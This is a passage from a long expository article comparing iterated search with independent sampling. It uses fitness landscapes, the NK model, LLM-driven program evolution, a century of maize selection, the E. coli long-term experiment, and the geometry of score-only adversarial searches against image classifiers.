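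When a search edits finished programs, the bound instead measures the distance from the same chain of 100 edits without selection, and that chain may already be far from the base model.

In the normal model, if edits vary as much as fresh draws, 100 unselected edits produce a random walk whose final scores have a standard deviation of 10 in the original units, because variances add. The hill climb's gain of 154 is therefore 15.4 standard deviations of the unselected chain. This is within Mroueh's limit, √(2 × KL), which is 16.7 at 140 nats. If the gain is instead measured against the base model's own normal scores, the same limit implies a divergence of at least 154²/2, or about 11,800 nats.

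Under the bound, divergence can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the rarity of the results can grow exponentially. A divergence of 140 nats, the limit for 100 rounds, corresponds to a factor of about 10^61 in probability. A best-of-n search that ran complete chains of edits without selecting along the way, then kept the best final result, would need about 2 × 10^61 chains to have the same limit. Going from 100 rounds to 200 doubles the limit to 280 nats and squares the factor to about 10^122.

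### Counting ones

In a standard test case from the theory of evolutionary algorithms, each candidate is a string of n zeros and ones, and the evaluator returns only the total number of ones. Drawing whole strings at random takes 2^n tries on average to find the string of all ones.

A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps one string. In each round, it makes a copy in which each digit flips independently with probability 1/n, and the copy replaces the original unless it scores lower. With d zeros left, the chance that a particular zero flips and every other digit stays the same is at least 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.72. Flipping any one of the d zeros raises the score, so the chance of progress in a round is at least d/(e·n), and the average wait is at most e·n/d rounds.

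Adding the waits from d = n down to d = 1 gives at most e·n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) rounds, which is of order n log n. The sum in parentheses is the same harmonic sum as for the lock. The factor n appears because the algorithm flips digits at random, whether or not they are wrong, and the factor e appears because many copies that fix a zero also turn a one into a zero. For 100 digits, the algorithm needs at most about 1,400 rounds on average, while random drawing needs about 10^30 tries. For 200 digits, the algorithm needs at most about 3,200 rounds, and random drawing about 10^60 tries.

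## When stepwise gains add up and when they stop

In the lock and string-of-ones problems, some single change always raises the score until the search reaches the target, so a hill climb can be slow but can't get stuck. On many other problems it can get stuck, and how soon depends on how scores are arranged among similar candidates.

### Peaks and neighbours

Biologists call this arrangement a fitness landscape. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. Neighbours are usually one edit apart. For example, a string of 20 binary digits has 20 neighbours, one for each digit that could flip.

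A local peak is a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours. A hill climb that makes one edit at a time and accepts only gains stops at the first peak it reaches. The biologist Sewall Wright worried about this when he introduced the landscape picture in 1932. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes him as writing that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, although innumerable other peaks were higher.

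Ruggedness is how little a candidate's score tells about the scores of its near variants. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, measure it with a correlation. For pairs of candidates x and y that differ in d places,

ρ(d) = (average of F(x)·F(y) − m²) / v,

where F is the score, and m and v are the mean and variance of all scores. If ρ(1) is close to 1, a single edit leaves most of the score intact. If ρ(1) is 0, an edited candidate is no better than a fresh random one. Geneticists call that extreme the "house of cards", because one change brings down everything built so far.

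The correlation also shows why progress slows. If scores are roughly normal, the variants of a candidate z standard deviations above the mean average only ρ(1) × z, so the higher the incumbent's score, the more a typical edit lowers it. If the best of ten edits always replaces the incumbent, the average loss cancels the gain from selection at about 6.7 standard deviations when ρ(1) = 0.9, and at about 22 when ρ(1) = 0.99. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that improving edits never run out.

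### The NK model

Stuart Kauffman's NK model makes ruggedness adjustable. A candidate has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part contributes a random number to the score that depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. Flipping one part therefore redraws about K + 1 of the N contributions. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) gives the correlation with the original score after s random flips as (1 − (K + 1)/N)^s.

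With K = 0, each part has one better state regardless of the other parts' states, so there is a single peak. A random start has about half the parts right, so reaching the peak takes about N/2 improvements. For N = 20, finding those ten improvements takes just under 60 random flips on average.

When K = N − 1, flipping any bit redraws the whole score. A string and its N neighbours then have N + 1 independent scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so the string is a local peak with probability 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 50,000 for N = 20.

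Climbs on this landscape are short. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that each step up roughly halves the number of candidates that score higher. Once fewer than about one candidate in N is better, the climber probably has no better neighbour. The number of steps is therefore proportional to log N, which gives three or four steps for N = 20, and the number of tries is proportional to N.

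*Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model* describes such a climb as a sequence of increasing but independent values. After t different candidates, the incumbent is the best of t independent draws, so the hill climb does exactly as well as best-of-n until it reaches a peak. After that, the climb gains nothing, while independent sampling can still find better candidates.

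Most problems lie between these extremes. In one version of the model that Hwang and colleagues analyse, the parts are divided into separate blocks and interact only within their block. In a block of five parts, a local peak is the best of six independent values, which for normal scores averages 1.27 standard deviations above the block's mean. Over twenty blocks, these gains add up to 25 block standard deviations. Because the blocks vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √20, or 4.5, times that of one block. An average peak is therefore 5.7 standard deviations above the mean total.

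| How the parts interact | Average local peak, N = 100 | Average local peak, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (K = 0) | 5.6 | 17.8 |
| In separate blocks of five | 5.7 | 17.9 |
| All together (K = N − 1) | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Heights are measured in standard deviations of random candidates' scores. When the search can improve blocks separately, the height grows with the square root of the number of blocks. If every part depends on every other, searching a candidate with a thousand parts reaches no higher than the best of 1,000 random candidates. Some interaction lowers the height only a little, as long as improving one region of a candidate doesn't affect most of the others.

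### Needles and traps

A needle-in-a-haystack function gives one string a score of 1 and every other string 0. Iterated search has no partial gains to keep on this function, just as a weasel program would have none if it could check only the whole line. With strings of 20 binary digits, independent sampling finds the needle after about a million draws on average. Any search that never repeats a string takes about half a million, so no method can improve on independent sampling by more than a factor of two.

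A deceptive function is worse, because its partial credit rewards moves away from the best answer. Suppose a 20-digit binary string scores one point for each zero, except that the string of all ones scores 100. A hill climb that flips single digits reaches all zeros from almost every start. The simple evolutionary algorithm that solved the counting problem can leave all zeros only by flipping all 20 digits in one round, which takes about 10^26 rounds on average. Independent sampling still needs only about a million draws.

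That comparison applies only to finding the top. With 1,000 tries, both methods almost certainly miss it, but the hill climb reaches a score of 20 and independent sampling reaches about 17. Deception therefore hurts iteration only when independent sampling has a realistic chance of finding the answer that iteration misses.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Their theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and it compares algorithms that never score the same candidate twice. Averaged with equal weight over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, any two such algorithms have the same probability of producing any given sequence of m scores, for any number of tries m. The best score after m tries therefore has the same distribution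 for both.

The reason is the same as for the NK model with K = N − 1. When every assignment of scores to candidates is weighted equally, the scores already seen carry no information about the remaining ones. For each assignment in which the next candidate scores well, others match all the scores seen so far but have that candidate scoring badly.

The result also holds for smaller collections of problems, but only those in which shuffling the candidates' scores always produces another problem in the collection. The needle functions qualify, since shuffling just moves the needle. Counting ones does not, because neighbouring strings would no longer have similar scores after a shuffle.

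The evaluators people write are very different from a uniform draw from all assignments. For example, if a circle in a packing has room to grow, increasing its radius by 0.001 raises the sum of the radii by 0.001. The theorem still rules out a general argument that iteration must outperform parallel sampling. Any advantage has to come from a match between the edits and the structure of the problem, so the next step is to measure some real landscapes.

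### Landscapes that biologists have measured

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) mapped part of the gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim targets in the bacterium *E. coli*. They varied nine DNA letters in all 4^9 = 262,144 combinations and grew the bacteria together in the antibiotic in six parallel cultures. They sequenced the bacteria before and after growth to see which variants had multiplied, and obtained a fitness value for 99.7% of the combinations.

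About 93% of the variants barely worked. The researchers analysed a connected network of 135,178 working variants and their neighbours, and found 514 local peaks, only 74 of them high. Yet when they simulated a million climbs from random starting points, 76.5% ended on a high peak, after an average of 5.6 steps. Upward paths led to a typical high peak from 69% of all variants, but to a typical low peak from only 28 variants.

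By a rough calculation, iteration was about eight times as efficient as random sampling here. Drawing variants at random would take about 1,800 tries to hit one of the 74 high peaks. A climb that scores all 27 neighbours of each variant it visits needs at most about 180 tries, or about 230 per success once failed climbs are included. The advantage is modest because nine letters leave room for only a few steps, and it would be smaller if variants that score nearly as well as the peaks also counted as successes.

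The real landscape is much smoother than randomly shuffled versions of it. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, got about 5,900 peaks when they shuffled all the measured scores, and about 1,500 when they shuffled only those of the working variants. They found an error in the calculation by Papkou and colleagues, who had described the number of peaks as similar to that of a maximally rugged landscape.

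Li and Zhang then repeated the climbs on five other measured landscapes. Across all six, the chance of ending among the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%, compared with about 25% on simulated landscapes with no correlation. In a simulated NK model with nine four-letter sites, the chance fell from 100% to 24.8% as K rose from 0 to 8. They note that random measurement errors create false peaks, so the real landscapes may be smoother than the measured ones.

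Stepwise climbs succeeded much less often on landscapes measured in a more recent experiment. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, measured how strongly more than 30,000 short DNA sequences let each of three proteins switch off a gene. Each landscape had over 2,000 peaks, and only about 10% of simulated populations reached a peak with strong regulation, though this was still better than on comparable random landscapes.

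Most of these experiments cover eight or nine positions, while a program has thousands of places to change. Li and Zhang point out that a peak no upward path can reach when few sites vary often becomes reachable when very many do. Small measured landscapes may therefore exaggerate the problem of getting stuck.

### When a language model makes the edits

A language model can return any program in response to any prompt, so almost no program is a strict local peak. The search stops because the next improvement takes too long to find. If one proposal in 5,000 would improve on the current best program and the budget allows 500 more proposals, the chance of any further progress is about 10%.

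Large edits can reach improvements that small ones can't. Suppose a program would run faster with a different data structure, but every function that uses the old one would need rewriting. Each half-finished version crashes, so an editor that changes one line at a time would have to go through many broken versions before reaching the faster one. A model can make the whole change in a single proposal. It can also read the task description, which may contain information that the scores don't.

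Such knowledge has limits. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) analysed more than 5,000 measured biological landscapes and found that predictive models were less accurate on the more rugged ones. A model that has to guess which edit will help probably has the same difficulty.

The landscape also depends on the editor. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit small programs that steer an agent around a grid, in chains of 300 successive edits without selection. In 87% of 150 chains, a small Gemini model produced fewer than 20 different "skeletons", or control structures with the details stripped out. A classical operator that replaced random pieces of a program averaged 143. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

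The prompt's wording strongly affected how many different skeletons each chain produced. The instruction "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140 per chain on average, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. Models differed as much as prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 used a single skeleton in its most repetitive chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning used 225 in its most varied one, though the team ran each combination of model and prompt only once. The programs were also written in a toy language, and selection might have pushed the models out of these loops. Still, if an editor keeps returning to the same few designs, a round of ten proposals may contain only two or three different ones.

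Asking a model for a bigger or smaller change doesn't reliably produce one. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) evolved rules for trading futures and measured the size of an edit by how often the new rule acted differently from the old one. When they first asked a small model for a "low", "medium" or "high" change, the correlation between the requested and actual size was 0.02. After they trained it on measured changes in behaviour, the correlation was 0.82, and the search also improved faster within the same budget.

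There is less direct evidence on how rugged program landscapes are. Liu and colleagues ran evolutionary searches of up to 2,000 evaluations on six algorithm-design tasks with six older models, treating two programs as neighbours if one was made from the other. They call the landscapes highly rugged, but they judged this from plots. Their numerical measures describe how densely the programs were linked and don't compare parents' scores with their offspring's.

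*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each of 100 iterations, from four evolutionary systems. The winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. About 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Most edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise the score.

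Those short lineages resemble climbs on a rugged landscape, which end after a few steps. They would also fit a smoother landscape on which the model takes large steps, or a search that uses most of its budget on branches that produce no improvement. Lineage depth can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that 100 iterations accumulate far fewer than 100 gains.

### Lucky scores

So far, each candidate has had one fixed score, but many evaluators are noisy. A program that uses random numbers may do better on one run than the next, and a language model judge may give the same candidate different scores.

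Noise is especially harmful to a hill climb that never rescores its current best candidate. Suppose 1,000 proposals are all equally good, and each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best recorded score will still climb to about 3.2 points above the true value, so the progress curve will look healthy even though nothing has improved.

The inflated record then blocks real progress. A new proposal that is truly one point better has about a one in 80 chance of beating it. If the system rescored the incumbent for each comparison, the better proposal would win about 76% of the time.

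Averaging several scores per candidate reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many evaluations. Rescoring only the incumbent and the few proposals that appear to beat it takes fewer. Neither method helps if a program scores well because a fixed set of test cases happens to favor it, since it will get the same inflated score each time, and only fresh data can reveal the error.

Two of the studies included such a check. In the trading experiment, the selected rules had an average Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.44 on the data used for selection and 0.45 on later data. Changes in the markets may explain part of the drop. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on private tests. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve had raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606.

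### Getting unstuck, and what it costs

The simplest remedy for a bad peak is to restart from a new random candidate. If each climb has a 10% chance of reaching a strong peak, as in the gene-regulation experiment, 22 climbs give a 90% chance of at least one success. If the chance is 76.5%, as in the antibiotic experiment, two climbs are enough to exceed 90%. But the finished climbs are independent samples, so additional restarts bring diminishing returns. Restarts also divide the budget, which can end a slow climb before its later gains. If a language model begins most runs with the same design, the restarts may not differ much.

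Keeping a population gives weaker candidates with better long-term prospects time to develop, but it slows progress in each round. The best of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the best five average 0.74. A search that breeds equally from those five therefore has about half the selection pressure of one that keeps only the best. Requiring the survivors to differ from one another reduces the pressure further, because a low-scoring candidate is sometimes kept for its novelty.

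A search can also accept some losses. In simulated annealing, a proposal that scores Δ lower than the incumbent replaces it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the search gradually lowers. At T = 1, the search accepts a loss of one point 37% of the time and a loss of three points 5% of the time. This lets it cross shallow valleys, but it uses evaluations going downhill and may drift away from a good region. If T is too high, the search loses gains as fast as it makes them, much as the lock does above its error threshold.

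Stepwise search still has almost no chance of crossing a deep valley. On the deceptive string, a search that flips one digit at a time would have to accept 19 losses to get from all zeros to all ones. At T = 1, the chance of accepting all 19 in a row is about one in 180 million, even if the search proposed the right flip every time.

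## A century of artificial selection as a test

Breeding is an iterated search in which each round takes one generation. Breeders measure a trait, choose the best plants or animals as parents, and choose again among the offspring. A few experiments have continued for 100 generations or more, so they show how long stepwise gains can last in real populations.

### The breeder's equation

The standard prediction for one generation is

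R = i · h² · σ.

The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The trait's standard deviation is σ. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen parents' average is above the population's. Heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. It is below 1 when part of that advantage comes from, for example, good soil or a combination of genes that reproduction breaks up. The earlier model of repeated best-of-n kept all of each gain, which in effect set h² to 1.

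The Illinois Agricultural Experiment Station began a maize experiment in 1896 whose records supply real numbers. Winter (1929), in *The Mean and Variability as Affected by Continuous Selection for Composition in Corn*, reports that the founding stock was 163 ears with an average oil content of 4.70%. Figures in Dudley's *From Means to QTL* (2007) imply a standard deviation of about 0.41 percentage points. To start a high-oil line, the breeders planted the 24 oiliest ears. In a normal distribution, the top 24 of 163 average 1.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.64 points, and the chosen ears really did average 0.63 points above it. With the heritability of 0.50 that Dudley gives for the first nine generations, the predicted response is

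R = 1.56 × 0.50 × 0.41 ≈ 0.32 points.

Over those nine generations the line gained 0.22 points per generation, with a standard error of 0.07. This illustrates the equation more than it tests it, because the figure of 0.50 is the line's progress over the same nine generations divided by the accumulated advantage of the selected parents.

For most of the experiment, the breeders kept about one ear in five, which gives a selection intensity of i = 1.40 and a response of 0.29 points per generation. If nothing else changed, fifty generations would add 14.4 points and take the high-oil line to 19%. A low-oil line selected equally hard would fall below zero in its 17th generation, which is impossible. The predicted gap between the two lines after fifty generations is 28.7 points, but the actual gap was 14.35 points, almost exactly half.

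### One hundred generations of maize

The chemist C.G. Hopkins started four lines from the 163 ears, selecting for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each line began with 24 ears, planted in separate rows on an isolated plot. After nine years the breeders began removing the male flowers from alternate rows and taking seed only from those rows, to reduce inbreeding. Until 1921 they used only the highest-yielding of these rows, which weakened selection for oil and protein but kept the plants vigorous. More recently they have analysed 60 ears per line each year and kept 12.

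The table's figures for 1896 and 1924 come from Winter, those for 1947 from Woodworth and Leng's *Illinois chemical strains*, and those after 100 generations from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* (Bodnar, Schroder and Scott, 2016).

| Line | 1896 | 1924 | 1947 | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.70% | 9.86% | 13.45% | 20% |
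| Low oil | 4.70% | 1.51% | 0.76% | 1% |
| High protein | 10.92% | 16.60% | 19.24% | 32% |
| Low protein | 10.92% | 8.38% | 5.11% | 4% |

The final figures depend on how the researchers measured them. Dudley reports that in trials that grew several generations side by side, the high-oil line had 22.4% oil at generation 100 and the high-protein line had 26.9% protein at generation 99.

An oil content of 20% is 37 standard deviations above the founding average. Geneticists often measure gains in genetic standard deviations, which leave out the variation that offspring don't inherit. With a heritability of 0.50, one genetic standard deviation is about 0.29 percentage points of oil, so the line rose by just over 50 of them.

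The selected line averaged 20% oil, 37 standard deviations above the founding mean. If oil content followed a normal curve, one would have to analyse about 10^299 founding ears to expect a single ear with that much oil. For 32% protein, about 20 standard deviations above the mean, the same calculation gives 10^91. The breeders analysed roughly 10,000 ears per line. The best of 10,000 founding ears would have had about 6.3% oil, and its offspring would have averaged about 5.5%.

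The exponent of 299 is not reliable, because a sample of 163 ears shows the shape of the distribution only out to two or three standard deviations. The same curve also gives a small probability to negative oil content, which is impossible.

Counting genes gives a very different estimate. Dudley estimated that the high-oil and low-oil lines at generation 76 differed by the equivalent of 54 genes of equal effect, and that the high-oil variant of each had a frequency of about 0.25 in the founding stock. A plant carries two copies of each gene, so the chance that one founding plant had all 108 high-oil copies was 0.25^108, or about one in 10^65. For the 16.6% oil the line had reached by generation 70, the normal curve gives one in 10^182. The two estimates differ so much partly because they imply different amounts of genetic variation at the start. On either estimate, no one could have grown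 enough founding ears to find such a plant.

### Why the gains lasted

Strictly, the breeder's equation covers only one generation, because selection makes some gene variants more common and others rarer, which changes the heritable variation in the next generation. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) describes the usual solution, Ronald Fisher's "infinitesimal model". It assumes infinitely many genes, each with a tiny effect, so that selection can move the average a long way while hardly changing the frequency of any one variant.

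Even then, a small population loses variation by chance. The effective population size, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate. Each generation loses 1/(2Nₑ) of the remaining heritable variation. If the response to selection shrinks in proportion, the responses form a geometric series that sums to 2Nₑ times the first response. Hill gives this sum as the limit on the response that selection can produce from the founding variation.

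By generation 70, inbreeding in all four Illinois lines had passed 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that no variation is left. That implies an effective size of at most about 22, which limits the total gain to 44 × 0.29, or about 12.6 percentage points of oil. On this model, the high-oil line should have reached 13.1% oil after 48 generations and 16% after 100, and never passed 17.3%. It reached 13.45% after 48 generations, a match that may be partly luck, but at least 20% after 100. Either the founding stock held more usable variation than the simple model allows, or new variation arose.

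Several things probably contributed:

- **Many genes of small effect.** Hill cites a genetic analysis that found about 50 regions of the genome affecting oil, none of which accounted for more than about 0.3 points of a 17-point difference between the lines. Many of the high-oil variants were rare at first. As selection makes a rare variant more common, it adds to the variation for a while before using it up.
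- **Recombination.** Each founding ear had only some of the useful variants, and mating brought variants from different ears together in one plant.
- **New mutations.** Hill puts the heritability that mutation adds at about 0.1% per generation. That is little in any one year, but it arrives every year.

Geneticists disagree about how much mutation mattered. Dudley thinks it may have been less important than the founding variation and interactions between genes, through which a variant with no effect in one genetic background can become useful in another. His evidence for such interactions is that several crosses between high-oil and low-oil lines had less oil than the average of their parents. Hill interprets the gene-mapping results as showing that the genes' effects mostly add up. According to calculations he cites, most of the response came from the founding stock, but some must have come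 from mutation. Experiments on inbred mice show that mutation alone can produce a response to selection. In one, described in Hill's *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals and maize*, lines selected for high and low body weight started with almost no genetic variation and differed by about 20% of the average weight after 50 generations.

In maize, the heritability of oil content, the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Yet the high-oil line's progress slowed only from 0.22 to 0.16 points a generation, because oil content had come to vary much more from ear to ear. The chosen parents averaged about two points above the rest of the line in the later generations, up from a little under half a point in the first nine.

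The breeders also changed the environment by adding nitrogen fertiliser from generation 53, and the high-protein line's progress rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points a generation. Dudley suggests that some high-protein variants had previously had too little nitrogen to show an effect.

Early forecasts of a limit were inaccurate. After ten generations, the geneticist Edward East fitted curves to the results and concluded that progress was levelling off. Eighteen generations later, Winter found that the high-oil line had gained more since generation ten than before it.

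Winter also traced each line back through its mothers to a single founding ear. The ancestor of the high-protein line had 12.28% protein, slightly less than the average of the 24 ears selected with it, so a breeder who kept only the highest-scoring ear in 1896 would have discarded it.

### Reversals and plateaus

After 48 generations, the breeders split each line and began selecting part of it in the opposite direction. Oil content fell in the reversed high-oil line, showing that selection had not used up the variation. Seven generations later, the breeders began selecting part of that line for high oil again, and its oil content rose. The reversed low-oil line gained oil slowly at first, but was still gaining it in trials after 100 generations.

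Dudley reports that both original low lines did stop making progress after generation 76. Most of a kernel's oil is in its germ, the part that grows into a new plant, so selection for low oil shrank the germ. Winter describes an ear with only 0.69% oil in which 80% of the kernels had no germ, so they couldn't sprout and continue the line. The low-protein line probably reached a similar limit at about 4–5% protein.

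Earlier trials found that both low lines still had heritable variation at generation 65, so a plateau doesn't prove that variation has run out. A search can also stop because the remaining high-scoring variants fail some other requirement, much as a packing with overlapping circles fails the evaluator's check.

The high lines paid a price too. Between generations 65 and 100, the starch content of the high-oil line fell from 43.5% to 33.6%.

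### Chickens, cows and racehorses

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, are among the animals that have responded fastest to selection. Researchers have kept an unselected population from 1957, so they can raise old and new types together on the same feed. In one such trial, males of a 2001 commercial type weighed 4.40 kg at eight weeks, and males of the 1957 type weighed 1.01 kg. On a 1957 diet, they weighed 3.17 kg and 0.92 kg. Hill attributes about 80% of the total improvement to genetics.

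The modern birds died more often, with 6.8% dead by eight weeks compared with 4.0% of the older type, although their mortality was lower at the same weight. Leg health also declined, then recovered once breeders began selecting for it. According to the breeding company Aviagen, 75% of birds from its 2005 lines had good legs, compared with 68% from unselected lines dating from 1972. In dairy cattle, selection for milk yield reduced fertility by about 1% a year. In each case, selection on one measured trait damaged others that breeders were not yet selecting for.

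Racehorses are a reason not to trust the equation too far. Breeders favor winners as sires, and pedigree studies put the heritability of some measures of racing performance at almost 50%. Yet winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly changed since about 1950. Hill offers several explanations, including a physiological limit, and says he doesn't know which is right. The heritability estimates may be too high, because the offspring of famous stallions may get better trainers, and a pedigree analysis can attribute the effects of better training to genes.

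### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Maize and chickens reproduce sexually, but the long-term evolution experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* shows what iteration can do without sex. Every day, researchers move 1% of each of 12 cultures into fresh medium with limited glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Bacteria that grow faster leave more descendants, so selection happens without the researchers choosing which ones to keep.

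The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to compete against their own descendants. Fitness, w, is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor during such a competition. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment*, compare two curves fitted to the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations:

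- **Power law:** w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit.
- **Hyperbola:** w = 1 + 0.7007·t/(t + 4,431), which levels off at about 1.70.

The power law fitted better. To test it on new data, the team ran more than 1,100 further competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the bacteria gained 5.1%, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the hyperbola. No plateau had appeared by generation 60,000, though one could still appear later.

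The gains still became very small. Under the fitted power law, fitness rose by about 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by about 2% between generations 40,000 and 50,000. After many generations, doubling their number raises fitness by only about 7%. Returns from iterated search can therefore diminish almost as severely as those from independent sampling, but a flattening progress curve doesn't show that gains have stopped accumulating.

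In a model that reproduces the power law, the slowdown has two causes. A helpful mutation tends to add less to a cell that is already fit. And because the bacteria don't mate, helpful mutations in two different cells can't combine, so the two cells' descendants compete and one of the mutations is usually lost.

The size of these gains also depends on how fitness is defined. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that the choice between measuring fitness per generation and per growth cycle can change how the same mutants rank and whether mutations seem to interact. The exponent of 0.095 is therefore specific to the fitness scale used in this experiment and can't be converted directly into nats or standard deviations.

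### From breeding to other searches

The breeder's equation applies to any search that makes new candidates from selected ones, as long as someone measures its terms. In a program search, the counterpart of heritability is the average share of a parent's lead that its edited versions keep. If the selected programs score ten points above the rest and their edited versions average four points above, heritability is 0.4. Noisy scores and edits that usually break something both lower this figure. When heritability is near zero, a search gains almost nothing from iteration, even with strong selection.

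The trade-off between how fast gains come and how long they last also carries over. Choosing the single best of 60 ears gives a selection intensity of 2.3, compared with about 1.4 for the best 12. But if this cut the effective population size to two, the total gain would be limited to only four times the first generation's gain, or about 1.9 points of oil. A hill climb doesn't have to run out of variation, because a language model can add more to a program at any time, but the risk is greater with models that keep returning to the same few designs.

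Hill climbing has no exact counterpart to sexual recombination, because it has only one incumbent and nothing to cross it with. Keeping the best 12 ears of 60 means choosing one of about 1.4 trillion possible groups, or up to 28 nats of selection in one year. Keeping the best one of 60 proposals gives at most ln 60, or 4.1 nats. Mating lets a later plant benefit from selection among many different ancestors, whereas a program in a hill climb has only one line of descent. Evolutionary systems can imitate recombination by putting several programs in one prompt, but the model may copy one program and ignore the others. Two good halves of a program may also fail to work together, while most of the oil genes in maize had additive effects.

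Maize breeding and program search also differ in what each round requires. A maize breeder waits a year for each round but needs only 60 chemical analyses and a ranking to make the selection. The breeder doesn't have to know which genes matter, and the plants produce the new combinations themselves. A program search can finish a round in minutes, but it needs a model to write every proposal. One hundred rounds of maize breeding took a century, so the record shows how far selection can go, but not how quickly a computer search would get there.

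## Random noise and iterated attacks on image classifiers

Image classifiers allow a more direct comparison of iteration and independent sampling than maize does. A classifier takes little compute to run, and researchers have attacked the same networks with random noise, with searches that use only the networks' output scores, and with searches that follow the gradient.

### Adversarial examples and their size

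A classifier takes an image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a score for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so d = 150,528. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes the classifier choose the wrong class. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) requires the change to be no larger than a limit ε and the result to be a valid image.

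The goal of the search is to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin falls below zero, the label changes.

Two common measures of a change's size are the ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ size, which is the largest change to any one number. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each number change by up to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. If all d numbers change by ε, the ℓ2 length is ε√d, so a change of 0.05 to each of 150,528 numbers has an ℓ2 length of 19.4.

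### The geometry of a linear classifier

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the image. A change to the image then moves the margin in proportion to the change's length and the cosine of its angle with the gradient, the direction in which the margin changes fastest. This cosine is the change's effect as a fraction of the effect of an equally long change along the gradient, so we can use it to compare searches.

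The squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. By symmetry each averages 1/d, so a typical cosine is 1/√d, or 1/388. The cosines of random directions closely follow a normal curve with this standard deviation.

The best of n random directions therefore has about √(2 ln n/d) times the gradient's effect. For 10,000 draws, the average maximum is 3.85 standard deviations, which is 3.85/388, or about 1%, of the gradient's effect.

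Now suppose the search takes small random steps of length s and keeps each one only if it helps. After T tries:

1. About T/2 steps have helped. The average of the positive half of a normal curve is √(2/π), or 0.80 standard deviations, so each kept step advances 0.80 × s/√d along the gradient.
2. These advances all point the same way, so they add up to 0.40 × T × s/√d.
3. The sideways parts of the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add. Their total length is about s × √(T/2).
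4. Dividing the advance by the sideways length gives √(T/(πd)), or 14.5% for T = 10,000. Dividing by the full length instead gives 14.4%.

Over T steps, useful movement grows in proportion to T, but useless movement grows only in proportion to √T, so alignment improves in proportion to √T.

A search could also use the steps that fail. On a linear classifier, a step that raises the margin would lower it equally if reversed, so reversing the bad steps brings the result to about 20%. Weighting each direction by its measured effect, a simple form of gradient estimation, comes close to √(T/d), or 26%. That is the limit for a search that starts without knowing the gradient, because T measurements give the gradient only along T directions.

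| Tries | Best random direction | Small steps, kept if they help | Limit using scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 14% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 42% | 82% |

With ten tries, the two methods differ little. To match a stepwise search with 10,000 tries, independent sampling would need more than 10^600 draws. The best of 10,000 independent draws has a KL divergence of 8.2 nats from a single random draw. In the stepwise search, each kept step has passed a fifty-fifty test, which contributes ln 2 nats, so 5,000 kept steps can accumulate up to about 3,500 nats relative to 5,000 unselected steps.

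An attacker who can compute the gradient doesn't need to search this way. On a linear classifier, a single gradient step is the best possible change, so further steps add nothing. Comparing gradient attacks with random noise therefore mixes the benefit of iteration with the benefit of much better information. The two middle columns of the table are a fairer test of iteration because both methods use only scores, as most program searches do.

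### Measured distances on real networks

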